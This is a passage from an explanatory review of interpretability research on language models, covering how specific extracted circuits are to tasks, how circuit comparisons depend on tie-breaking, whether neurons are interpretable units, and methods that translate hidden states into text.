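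For each task, they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, keeping the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit contained the components found in at least half of those 1,000 circuits. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the components, and once with single neurons, which here are the individual numbers an MLP layer calculates between its two matrices.

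| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger components recurred from example to example, but for a given task, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing its own. Neurons were much more specific to a task, but most of those that mattered for one example didn't matter for most other examples.

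In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. An MLP layer is so large that losing one could disrupt almost any task, so this overlap doesn't show that the model uses the same method for all of them. Addition relied partly on components of its own, since removing those that belonged only to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

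The scoring method had a surprisingly large effect on which circuits were found. A second method confirmed the contrast between large components and neurons. But for heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same tasks overlapped by only 23%, less than the 56% overlap between the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

Comparing a circuit with random sets of heads, as Prakash and colleagues did, shows that the circuit matters, but not that it matters for one task in particular. To show that certain heads compute the hurricane inference, researchers would also have to remove them and check that the model can still do an unrelated task, such as addition.

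### Comparing circuits between models

A claim that two models use the same circuit can depend on how the researchers break ties. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, a model might have to prove "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q.

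Researchers compared an ordinary model with one in which training kept 75% of the weights at zero. When they listed the ten most important attention heads in each, the average overlap was 0.67, roughly the value for two lists that share eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program ranked those by their order in the model. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were unchanged.

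Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily, so heads with the same role can have different numbers in separately trained models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests other ways to match circuits, such as by what they do or when they develop. In nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, heads that attend to the previous word emerged at around two billion tokens of training, but their positions in the models varied much more than their timing. The claim that models develop heads with this role therefore generalises better than a list of head numbers.

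Sheng and Fu also found some of the specificity that the larger components lacked in Li and Subramani's tests. Some of their proofs combined several rules, and the circuits for these proofs included parts that weren't in the circuits for the separate rules. Removing those parts from the model whose weights are mostly zero lowered its accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, but accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%.

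Researchers could run a similar test on the hurricane example by removing the components that a model uses only when it combines the storm with its knowledge of Galveston, then checking that it can still recall each fact separately.

### One circuit that mixes two methods

A circuit can also score well because it combines different ways of reaching an answer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by extracting a single circuit from a mixture of two tasks, addition and finding an object in a box. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

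| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the first two circuits barely works on the other's task, so the model probably handles the tasks differently. The mixed circuit does well on both, and it is impossible to tell from its scores that it contains two mechanisms. Most of its connections came from only one of the two original circuits.

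The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, for example with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 comparisons. Only one of them did in 86, and neither did in seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. This fits the earlier evidence that models use more than one signal to find objects.

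In a study that asks a model about hurricanes, the model might answer questions about New Orleans from memory and questions about the invented town of Velmora from the premise. If researchers extracted one circuit from both kinds of question, that circuit could score well without describing how the model answers either kind.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then extracting a circuit from each group. The grouping separated different tasks perfectly. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven comparisons where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. In the remaining comparisons, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method's groups are best treated as guesses to test.

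### What circuits can still establish

Shared benchmarks make it harder for researchers to choose a test that favours their own method. Mueller and colleagues provide fixed examples, fixed replacement sentences and a hidden test set for four tasks. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, so a method can't score well just because its inventors picked a convenient size. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit for the gift task, so they can check whether a method finds the right connections.

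Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume a task has a single correct circuit. The assumption is reasonable for a model built around a known circuit, but not for an ordinary model. A high score shows that a method finds small circuits that work, but there may be others.

New predictions can help choose between explanations that fit the original examples equally well. If the three-connection path in GPT-2 only counts names, it should wrongly choose John when the text mentions Mary more often than him. If the full model still chooses Mary, it must be doing something else. The removal-tag explanation of the box task passed such a test by predicting mistakes that the original task could not reveal.

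Such a test supports a description of the method, for example that the model marks an object as removed everywhere. The description could be right even if several sets of heads can carry out the method. It is also more useful than a list of heads for working out how a different model might fail.

### Are neurons the right units?

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network an explanation should refer to. Many stopped explaining behaviour in terms of single neurons because the same neuron often responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the concepts.

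*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions. Responses that seem unrelated often developed from an earlier one. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how weak a response must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one function.

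Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases.

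Other results also favour neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit made of neurons needs no more components than one made of sparse autoencoder features. In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, these features were no better than neurons for locating a particular concept.

Even if each neuron is easy to understand, a model may use too many of them for anyone to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the most active 8% of the neurons they tested in one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

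Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Neurons also can't explain the whole hurricane inference, because only attention heads can connect the storm to Peter's town.

### Translating hidden states into text

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus away from explaining networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that complete explanations have proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has been easier. The team now concentrates on work that could improve AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their output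 reveals less. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation method that uses two copies of the language model. The first copy learns to turn a hidden state into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed state is close to the original, so the description has to preserve useful information. The descriptions became more informative during training and could reveal, for example, a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

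Unlike a probe, such a description can suggest what a hidden state contains without anyone choosing a property to look for in advance. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their main examples with other methods. Anthropic already uses translation tools to monitor its models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

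The description of a hidden state can also mislead us about whether the model has already drawn an inference. Suppose a hidden state contains only the information that a hurricane hit Peter's town. The copy that writes the description is also a language model, so it might infer the damage itself and write "a town damaged by a hurricane". If the hidden state also contains the information that the town was damaged, the description might still mention only the hurricane and leave the second copy to infer the damage.

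To help tell these cases apart, researchers could change "damaged" to "intact" in the description, turn the edited description back into a hidden state, and put that state into the original model. If the model then answered that the school was open, that would be evidence that it uses information about damage. Researchers would also need to make an unrelated change to the description, to check that the translation itself doesn't alter the answer.

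Translations from successive layers might also show when the damage first appears. For single concepts, researchers can use the Jacobian lens, which uses derivatives to read the concepts that intermediate layers represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, partly by filtering out spurious words. Such a lens might find "Galveston" before "flooded" in a question about Peter's town. Researchers would still have to intervene on attention heads and MLP layers to learn which ones produced "flooded" and whether they used "Galveston" to do it.
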